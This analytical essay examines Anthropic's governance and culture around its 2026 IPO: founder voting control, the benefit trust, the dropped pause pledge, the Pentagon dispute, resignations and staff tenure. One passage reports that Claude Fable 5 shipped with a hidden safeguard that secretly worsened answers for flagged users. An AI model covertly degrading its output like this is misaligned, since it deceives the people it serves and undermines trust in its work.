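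Founder control is much newer. In September Anthropic asked shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The same site had earlier noted that Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power, and they had run the company that way for five years.

The founders' 50.1% doesn't count when the trust elects its four directors, and the trust has no vote on general matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding these two powers together as if they were shares of a single vote. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. For ordinary business decisions, it could do so only through the directors it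 elects.

Class N shares give Anthropic's partners a large stake in its profits but no say in how the company earns them. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that can give to charities or support the mission in other ways.

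### When outside shareholders oppose the founders

If an investor proposed that Anthropic raise its profit margins by relaxing its safety filters, and every holder of Class A stock voted in favour, the founders' company could still block the proposal. Its one share carries 50.1% of the votes.

A real vote would be less close, because the founders own Class A stock too. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. If all of Anthropic's roughly 13 billion outstanding shares were voting Class A stock, the founders would hold about 13% of that class, and outsiders could gather at most 44% of the total vote. Outsiders' actual maximum is lower because much of the stock is non-voting Class N. Selling more Class A shares to the public doesn't help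 outsiders, since the class as a whole still has 49.9% of the vote.

The founders can also keep their promise to give away 80% of their wealth and still control the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% without losing that control.

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, so four of the seven must agree. If they can't, the share copies the Class A vote, which gives outsiders their one chance to sway the result. For example, if three founders favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, a 60% majority of Class A would become a 60% majority overall. Amodei therefore does not control Anthropic's votes alone, and even with his sister he needs two more founders.

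The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups, with one group facing election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. This slows a hostile takeover, because a buyer can't replace every director at one meeting. It also makes the board slower to answer to shareholders with a fair complaint, which is one reason large American companies have mostly abandoned the arrangement.

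### When the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose the founders want to release a powerful model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They can advise the board and, if that fails, replace their four directors with people more likely to object.

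Like every other director, those directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, and they would have to decide for themselves rather than act as the trust's agents. But if all four agreed, they could outvote the other three and order management to hold the model back. They could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, since that is the board's decision. The founders could not remove these four directors in an ordinary shareholder vote.

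A change to Anthropic's charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the trust's directors can each block a change the other wants. This is the best protection for Anthropic's public benefit status, because neither side can easily abolish that status alone, whatever Delaware law would otherwise allow.

The trust can lack a majority of the sitting directors, because Anthropic promises it a majority of the board's "authorized members" and an authorised seat can be empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the charter then in force that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October. Its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the Amodei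 siblings and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

Under that charter, the chief executive broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over a dangerous model, Amodei would have decided. The seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trust could have filled it. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an extra approval, which might also slow an appointment.

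Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for the board to have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, because an agreement with California's attorney general lets its non-profit's safety committee halt a release. In practice, Anthropic's trustees might learn of a disputed release too late to change the board.

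OpenAI's history also shows that legal authority can fail when the staff reject it. Fortune (2026) recounts that after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to AI safety.

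Anthropic's directors would face a similar danger if they dismissed Amodei. He speaks to the whole company every two weeks, and its hiring favours people who believe in what he is trying to do. If his work on culture has made staff loyal to the mission, some might accept his removal for the mission's sake, but the more it has made them loyal to him, the weaker the trust is.

### Whether employees can help overrule the trust

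Employees may also have a formal role in such a dispute. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's independence depends partly on how Anthropic's staff would vote.

According to the summary of share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), only the trust's Class T stock elects and removes the trust's four directors. Employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Founders and employees therefore can't pool their votes to remove the trust's directors at an ordinary election. However, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for an exception.

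Changing the charter wouldn't normally work either. Under Delaware law, a change that harms the rights of one class of stock needs that class's consent as well as the board's approval. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could refuse consent.

Mowshowitz's reading therefore depends on a special override in either the charter or the trust's own agreement. Such a provision would not be surprising, since Fortune reported in June, before Anthropic created the founders' share, that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's arrangement. But loops found no override in the pre-IPO charter, which required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of other shareholders to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. He concluded that any way around the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

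Much would depend on the size of the required majority. An older charter set a threshold of 85% of general votes, excluding the trust's own, for changing the trust's stock, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. If the same threshold applied now and the founders' special share counted toward it, they would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Before September, they would have started with only their ordinary shares.

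Mowshowitz may well be right that founders and employees can together change or end the trust's powers, though that is different from being able to overrule any decision they dislike. That power would still be a large concession, because trustees who expected employees to side with Amodei might avoid confronting him. But employees could also refuse to side with him. People who joined for the mission could then use Class E to defend it without resigning, and the culture interview would affect who gets a vote as well as who gets hired.

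### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic argues that people with no financial interest in the company are better placed to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. It justifies founder control differently, calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing, which KSL quotes. The founders know the company well and see more of its work than the trustees do, but unlike the trustees, they have fortunes at stake. Giving power to both groups makes sense if each can catch the other's mistakes.

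Shareholders' votes also threaten a company that sometimes refuses revenue. An impatient investor might try to reverse a decision like Amodei's to keep the biological weapons filters despite their cost. An AI company also has an unusual reason to fear a takeover, since the buyer would get its models as well as its profits. Anthropic planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission might get hold of the trust's stock. In that event, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose.

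Founder control is common among technology companies, so by itself it is weak evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Fifteen of 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This should reassure investors somewhat, but founder control may not have caused the better returns, because founders with the most promising companies can also demand the most control.

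Critics worry about who oversees the trust. Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that Anthropic's founders had helped to choose the first ones. The founders' involvement could keep the trustees close to the mission or make them reluctant to oppose the founders. Trustees who pick their own successors may preserve either tendency for decades.

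Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' backgrounds support his view. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All four are accomplished and would be hard to bully, but none made their name in AI safety. In a dispute over a dangerous model, they would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Amodei. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was among the first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September.

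Another objection is that independent bodies of this kind can have too much power. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board that was free to pursue the brand's social mission. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of investments in Unilever after one of the board's political decisions. The law professor Jesse Fried, who considered the arrangement ill-conceived, told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did, and were hard to remove. An Anthropic shareholder could say the same about trustees who lose nothing if the company fails. A power to override the trustees would partly answer Fried's objection, but people who want the trust to stand up to the founders would then see it as weaker.

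Publishing the full rules would help with both complaints. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little. Anthropic's filing gave investors far more information than they had in the summer. The arrangement would be easier to trust if Anthropic also explained in plain language exactly which votes can change the trust and who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

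### Pressures that votes cannot stop

A shareholder who can't outvote the founders can still sell. If enough do, the share price falls, and Anthropic's equity becomes less useful for hiring and keeping staff. Directors can legally ignore the fall, but they would have to explain it to employees whose savings are mostly in the stock.

Anthropic's need for capital is another constraint, and the governance adviser Eric Ries sees it as the source of investors' remaining power. The immediate pressure is modest. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the company's commitments falls due in the year from 30 September. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, enough, with its existing cash, to pay that year's commitments three times over. Its ability to pay later commitments depends on revenue continuing to grow or on investors and lenders providing more.

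Some of those lenders have influence through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). An executive considering a long delay to a new model would have to consider the risk of missing such a target, even though Google's Class N shares give it no vote on the delay. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

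The special share lets the founders resist investors who want less caution, but it would protect them equally well if they became less cautious themselves. Anthropic has already loosened one of its published safety commitments, though no shareholder forced it to.

If some founders left, power would be concentrated further among those who remained. A majority of the continuing founders controls the special share, which survives as long as at least three of them remain. With only three left, two of them, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, could cast 50.1% of the votes. If it were the Amodeis, they would choose every director except the four whom the trust would still elect.

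## Keeping promises and hearing dissent

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had done well at "making everyone feel the mission, that we're sincere about the mission". Staff can test that claim only when following the mission would hurt the company, and they had two chances to do so within two weeks of the interview. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing models that it could not make safe. On 26 February it refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, although the government had threatened to punish it.

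### The promise to stop training

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. Once a model could do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready, as quoted in the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026). It later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

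The promise always had exceptions, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The research institute GovAI published their assessment, which gives their own views rather than the institute's. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. A year later it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed temporary measures while the company finished the required ones.

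Version 3.0, released on 24 February, removed the pledge. Anthropic made smaller revisions in the following months, up to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards are not ready, and a rival is careless | stop, unless Anthropic used its exception for rivals | free to continue, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |
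| Safeguards are not ready, and Anthropic has a clear lead | stop | delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Safeguards are not ready, and all close rivals have strong ones | stop | delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs |
| Protecting models from theft by a hostile state | required at higher levels of capability | recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | required | required, whatever rivals do |

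Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The promise to match careful rivals also applies only if every rival with such a model is careful, so Anthropic is released from it if even one such rival is reckless.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more. Every three to six months, it now issues a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress toward them.

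Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed slow government action, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that meeting the strictest standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible".

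Its main argument was that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would take the lead and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

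The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. It depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which the company's shareholders all have a financial reason to accept. Since some rival will nearly always be less careful, Anthropic could use the argument to excuse almost any decision to continue.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, then came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk each new model added. They thought dropping the pledge openly was more honest than either. But they still worried that a company reporting unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than one halting its work, and that Anthropic would be "grading its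 own homework". If the problem really is collective, Williams and Freund added, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, traders on a prediction market also came to see a pause as unlikely. They put the chance at roughly a third when the policy was new and at about 2% by June 2026.

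Many people believed the promise, including some staff. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a longtime critic of the company whom staff had told more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. After the change, Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. If so, the company let its employees misunderstand one of its best-known commitments for more than two years.

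Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. That is the most damaging criticism for a company that hires people for their motives. An employee who had turned down a better offer because of the pledge could not undo that choice. Mowshowitz did credit Anthropic for admitting the change well before a dangerous model forced a decision, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later.

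### Refusing the Pentagon

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on the day Anthropic published the new policy. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave it three days to drop both bans. This timeline comes from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

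In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each ban. He opposed surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought the weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense", and objected to them mostly because current AI was too unreliable to choose targets without a human. Employees who opposed all military use of AI would have found little support in his statement.

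Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to use AI for either purpose and said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). But Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law still allows, so a contract for all lawful uses would not have reassured him.

Parnell made a better argument when he said, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that the Pentagon would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Unlike a government that misuses surveillance, Amodei can't be voted out. Amodei partly conceded the point, writing that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it was free to choose another supplier. Still, declining to sell a product for two purposes is a modest use of a company's power, and the government had other AI companies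 to buy from. Parnell's objection would be stronger if Anthropic had tried to veto particular operations, which Amodei said it had never done.

The refusal led to Trump's ban on federal use of Claude and Hegseth's supply-chain label. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic also lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue for 2026 were at risk. In March, Amodei reassured customers that the label affected only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. Even so, Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

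Anthropic's business still grew. The lost contract was worth less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and private investors more than doubled their valuation of the company by late May. The refusal may have helped it with customers who wanted an AI company they could trust. But Amodei could not have counted on that in February, when the government was also threatening to use emergency powers to force him to remove the safeguards. The refusal is therefore good evidence that he was sincere.

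The government acted under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results so far. In late March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended one designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. In August the district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judges Katsas and Rao accepted that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national-security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented.

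On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still unresolved when new shareholders bought in at the IPO on 19 November, the day before his article appeared.

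Common Dreams reported that several employees publicly praised Amodei for the refusal, and the memo that leaked a week later doesn't change the decision they praised. Few people could have praised the pledge to stop training in the same way. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors reward visible restraint, such as turning down the Pentagon, but have no way to reward restraint during a model's development. On that view, Anthropic kept a promise that was good for its reputation and dropped the training pledge, which would mainly have cost it money.

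The essay gives another example. In June, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that secretly worsened the model's answers to anyone it flagged as using the model to develop a rival's advanced system. Anthropic had disclosed this in the fine print of a 319-page document, where outside researchers found it within hours. About a day later, the company made the safeguard visible and apologised. Outsiders got a quick correction because Anthropic had published the disclosure. When Anthropic doesn't publish a decision, only its employees are in a position to object.

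### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February. In a letter to colleagues, which he posted online, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises as well as AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to let values govern actions.

Quiroz-Gutierrez links to Sharma's post as criticism of the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Sharma wrote it two weeks before Anthropic announced the change. He may have known about the change in advance, but the post reads more like a general warning about pressure than a complaint about one decision.

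Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Both companies, he wrote, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He insisted that his departure was "not a marketing stunt" and left the AI industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. On a typical vesting schedule, he would have left before receiving any of his Anthropic shares.

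Anthropic had issued no official response by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low, which many headlines left out.

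Hubinger's reply is impressive as evidence of free speech at Anthropic, since he contradicted the upbeat message that a company usually wants weeks before a share sale. But it is alarming as a defence of the company, because Coxon had accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger, who heads the relevant research, agreed about the odds and stayed to help build the next model.

The two men may have disagreed mainly about what follows from competition. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while rivals kept advancing. Kaplan had cited the same pressure to explain why Anthropic should not commit to stopping. There is a case for staying and making Anthropic's models safer if rivals would build equally dangerous systems without it, but that case is much weaker if Anthropic's presence makes everyone go faster. Neither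 Coxon nor his former employer can easily prove which is true.

Anthropic stated these fears bluntly in its prospectus, where State of AI had expected safer language about lawsuits and reputation. Nolan found that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern. Investors therefore learned about the disagreement before they bought shares.

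### The staff letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The total combines several companies, so it is a poor measure of opinion at Anthropic. Anthropic had just over 3,000 staff that summer, so most of them would not have signed even if every signatory had worked there.

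Staff who signed the letter were asking the government for something close to what Anthropic had already recommended, which also made the letter less rebellious. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, the company's Anthropic Institute had published a paper, *When AI Builds Itself*, recommending that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the paper also revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

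Amodei called for a slowdown himself in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing, and wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could block dangerous training. He still opposes a general pause.

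His proposals go further than the letter in some ways, because they would restrict companies directly rather than develop tools for doing so later. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei does have an interest in such rules, but he would have one even if he were sincere, since Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because rivals had made no similar promise.

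The essays can't show that staff changed Amodei's mind, because the company was already moving in the same direction. Employees persuading Anthropic to observe the 60- to 90-day wait before any law required it would be stronger evidence of staff influence. The company would then lose time while its rivals carried on, which is the kind of sacrifice it declined to promise in February.

### Former allies

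On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pledge. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

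The length of the list is less informative than it looks, because the signatories disagree about what Anthropic should do. Some are safety researchers who want AI development to slow down, while others are "accelerationists" who want it to go faster. They could all call Anthropic hypocritical without agreeing on what a safe company would look like. The February policy change supports their best point, that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies.

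The next day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco as its shares began trading in New York. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI without people doing the work. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic until ten weeks earlier, addressed the crowd.

Nolan investigated the split for *Fortune* and published the results on 28 November. Her five sources on the culture, three of them former employees, said only that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its focus on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further, telling her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

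A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" and that "we remain true to our vision" of AI with safety and people at its centre. The reply restates the mission but doesn't address whether the culture has weakened. However, five people are few compared with a staff of more than 5,000, and former employees are more likely than current ones to be unhappy. Their description is also milder than the headline's "acrimonious breakup".

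The break with outside safety researchers could still affect the staff, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from that community. Some of them now work for a company that their friends publicly call dangerous. A few may leave over this. Others may decide that outsiders don't understand, and become less willing to listen to valid criticism.

### How staff can object

Besides arguing on Slack, employees can formally report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. They can do so anonymously and choose between the officer in charge of the policy and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on reports received, including those it could not confirm.

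AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that this whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct falls under separate rules, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI reviewed the policy. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service that some research partners can apparently use too.

The February change made this channel less useful. Before then, an employee who learned that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach of its central promise. Under the current policy, the company may be allowed to go ahead if it explains its decision in a Risk Report. The employee could complain if the report left something out or if Anthropic skipped a required step, but not solely because the decision was reckless.

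To object well, staff also need to know what is happening. Until July, everyone at Anthropic with ordinary clearance could read the full Risk Reports. Now the company promises the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. It cited its growth as one reason for the change, and limiting access to dangerous details is sensible when thousands of people have joined in a year. But 200 is less than 4% of the current staff. If the missing passages are important, most employees will have to rely on colleagues with the full text to notice a problem and speak up.

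People who leave Anthropic also have some protection. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism of the company, and Anthropic promises not to use them to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who signs such a clause may disclose that it exists. Anthropic made the promise after co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some earlier departure agreements had contained these clauses. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

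Confidentiality is a separate obligation that still limits what former staff can say. Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, said he chose his stories about Anthropic partly because telling them would not violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. Someone in Coxon's position can call Anthropic reckless, but might break a contract by revealing the test result that convinced him. The public then hears his opinion without the evidence, which makes it easier for Anthropic to dismiss.

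### What a resignation reveals

A resignation over safety can mean that a company has abandoned its values, or that it hired someone who took them seriously enough to leave. State of AI favours the second explanation for Coxon's resignation, arguing that a company that recruits people worried about extinction will sometimes lose one over that worry. A company where nobody cared about safety would have no such resignations.

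The small number of cases doesn't settle the question. If one employee in 20 left each year, a company with an average of 3,500 staff would lose 175 people. Sharma and Coxon would be two of the 175, and most of the others would have left without a public statement. Some of them may have had similar reasons for leaving but kept quiet, perhaps because of confidentiality or because they still owned shares.

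The economist Albert Hirschman studied the choice between leaving and complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyal members of an organisation tend to complain for longer before they leave, so a departure is a worse sign when it follows a serious attempt to change things from inside. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when they have a better alternative. Complaints can then decline as an organisation gets worse, because its best critics have left.

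It would therefore help to know what Sharma and Coxon tried before they resigned. If Coxon made his case to Amodei, got a proper answer and still disagreed, the culture worked reasonably well despite his resignation. If managers ignored him or advised him to drop the subject, the culture failed even if Anthropic was right about the risk. His remark that the safety work is sincere points towards the first possibility, but he had worked there for less than nine months and may not have seen how the company treats a more persistent critic.

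People who agree with him and stay provide better evidence, because they have more to lose. Hubinger still had his job when he endorsed Coxon's warning. If he keeps it and continues to speak this openly now that the company is listed, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic punishes dissent. If he and others like him suddenly went silent, that would be a bad sign, even if nobody resigned.

OpenAI shows what failure can look like. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned, saying that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic. If several senior people left one team at Anthropic with the same concrete complaint, that would be much stronger evidence against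 the company than the two resignations it has had so far.

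## Checking whether the culture has held

Most of Anthropic's employees joined less than a year ago. The company had 2,500 staff in February and 5,300 in November, so at least 2,800 people, or 53% of the workforce, arrived in those nine months. Some people did leave, and if the February staff did so at the rate the investment firm SignalFire found among Anthropic's first recruits, about 200 of them have gone and newcomers make up nearly 57% of the workforce. The culture could therefore have weakened because longer-serving employees changed or because newer ones never absorbed it.

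### How new the staff are

EconoTimes reported on the day of the IPO that the investor Paul Kedrosky put the median staff tenure at roughly nine months, a figure he inferred from the company's age and growth.

Kedrosky's estimate is slightly high, if anything. If nobody leaves, the median employee joined when the company was half its present size. Half of 5,300 is 2,650, which Anthropic passed soon after Amodei's February interview. With steady percentage growth, it would have reached that size about eight and a half months before the IPO. If it still had only just over 3,000 staff in August, as The Information reported, it probably passed 2,650 in April, which makes the median tenure about seven and a half months. Departures among earlier staff would shorten it further.

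Another check comes from *Saying Goodbye*, a farewell note Mello wrote to colleagues in the week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Mello had worked there for two years, longer than 86.5% of full-time staff according to an internal system. If nobody left during those two years, the full-time workforce grew more than sevenfold, doubling about every eight months. If growth was also steady, the median tenure was about eight months too, because half the staff would have joined since the last doubling.

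Such a short tenure is a sign of growth rather than discontent. A company that doubles in size every nine months has a median tenure of nine months even if nobody quits. At a company of constant size, the same median would usually mean that half the staff left every nine months.

Tenure still helps in judging how much teaching is needed to pass on the culture. In June, employees with less than two years' service outnumbered longer-serving ones by more than six to one, so many newcomers must have learned Anthropic's habits from people who had only just learned them. Personal ties may help, because new staff can more easily ask someone they already know how things work. Bent went from knowing almost nobody at Anthropic to having a friend or colleague join every couple of weeks. But hiring through friends can also make a company more insular.

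### Who stays and who moves

The best-known evidence that people like working at Anthropic comes from SignalFire (2025), which tracks the careers of some 650 million people. It found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff, the highest share among the main AI companies, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) described the figure as covering people hired over the previous two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines it more plausibly, as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later.

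Anthropic was small when it hired those people. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that it had grown from 85 employees at the start of the year, evidently 2023, to 300. The 80% retention rate is therefore based on perhaps a hundred people, and the lead over DeepMind amounts to about two of them. The gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. Meta's low figure is partly due to the roughly 21,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023, because layoffs lower a retention rate just as resignations do.

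Losing 20% of a group in two years is about 10.5% a year. SignalFire (2026) put annual attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9% among engineers and 13% among sales and design staff. Anthropic's early record looks good by comparison, but not exceptional. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since recent hires usually leave more readily than people who have been at a company for a decade.

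The 80% retention figure is well out of date, and SignalFire's 2026 report has no newer one for any AI company. It describes people who joined before Anthropic had much revenue, and nearly all the current staff arrived later. A new figure would also reflect the incentive to stay until equity vests, although Jacob Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his did.

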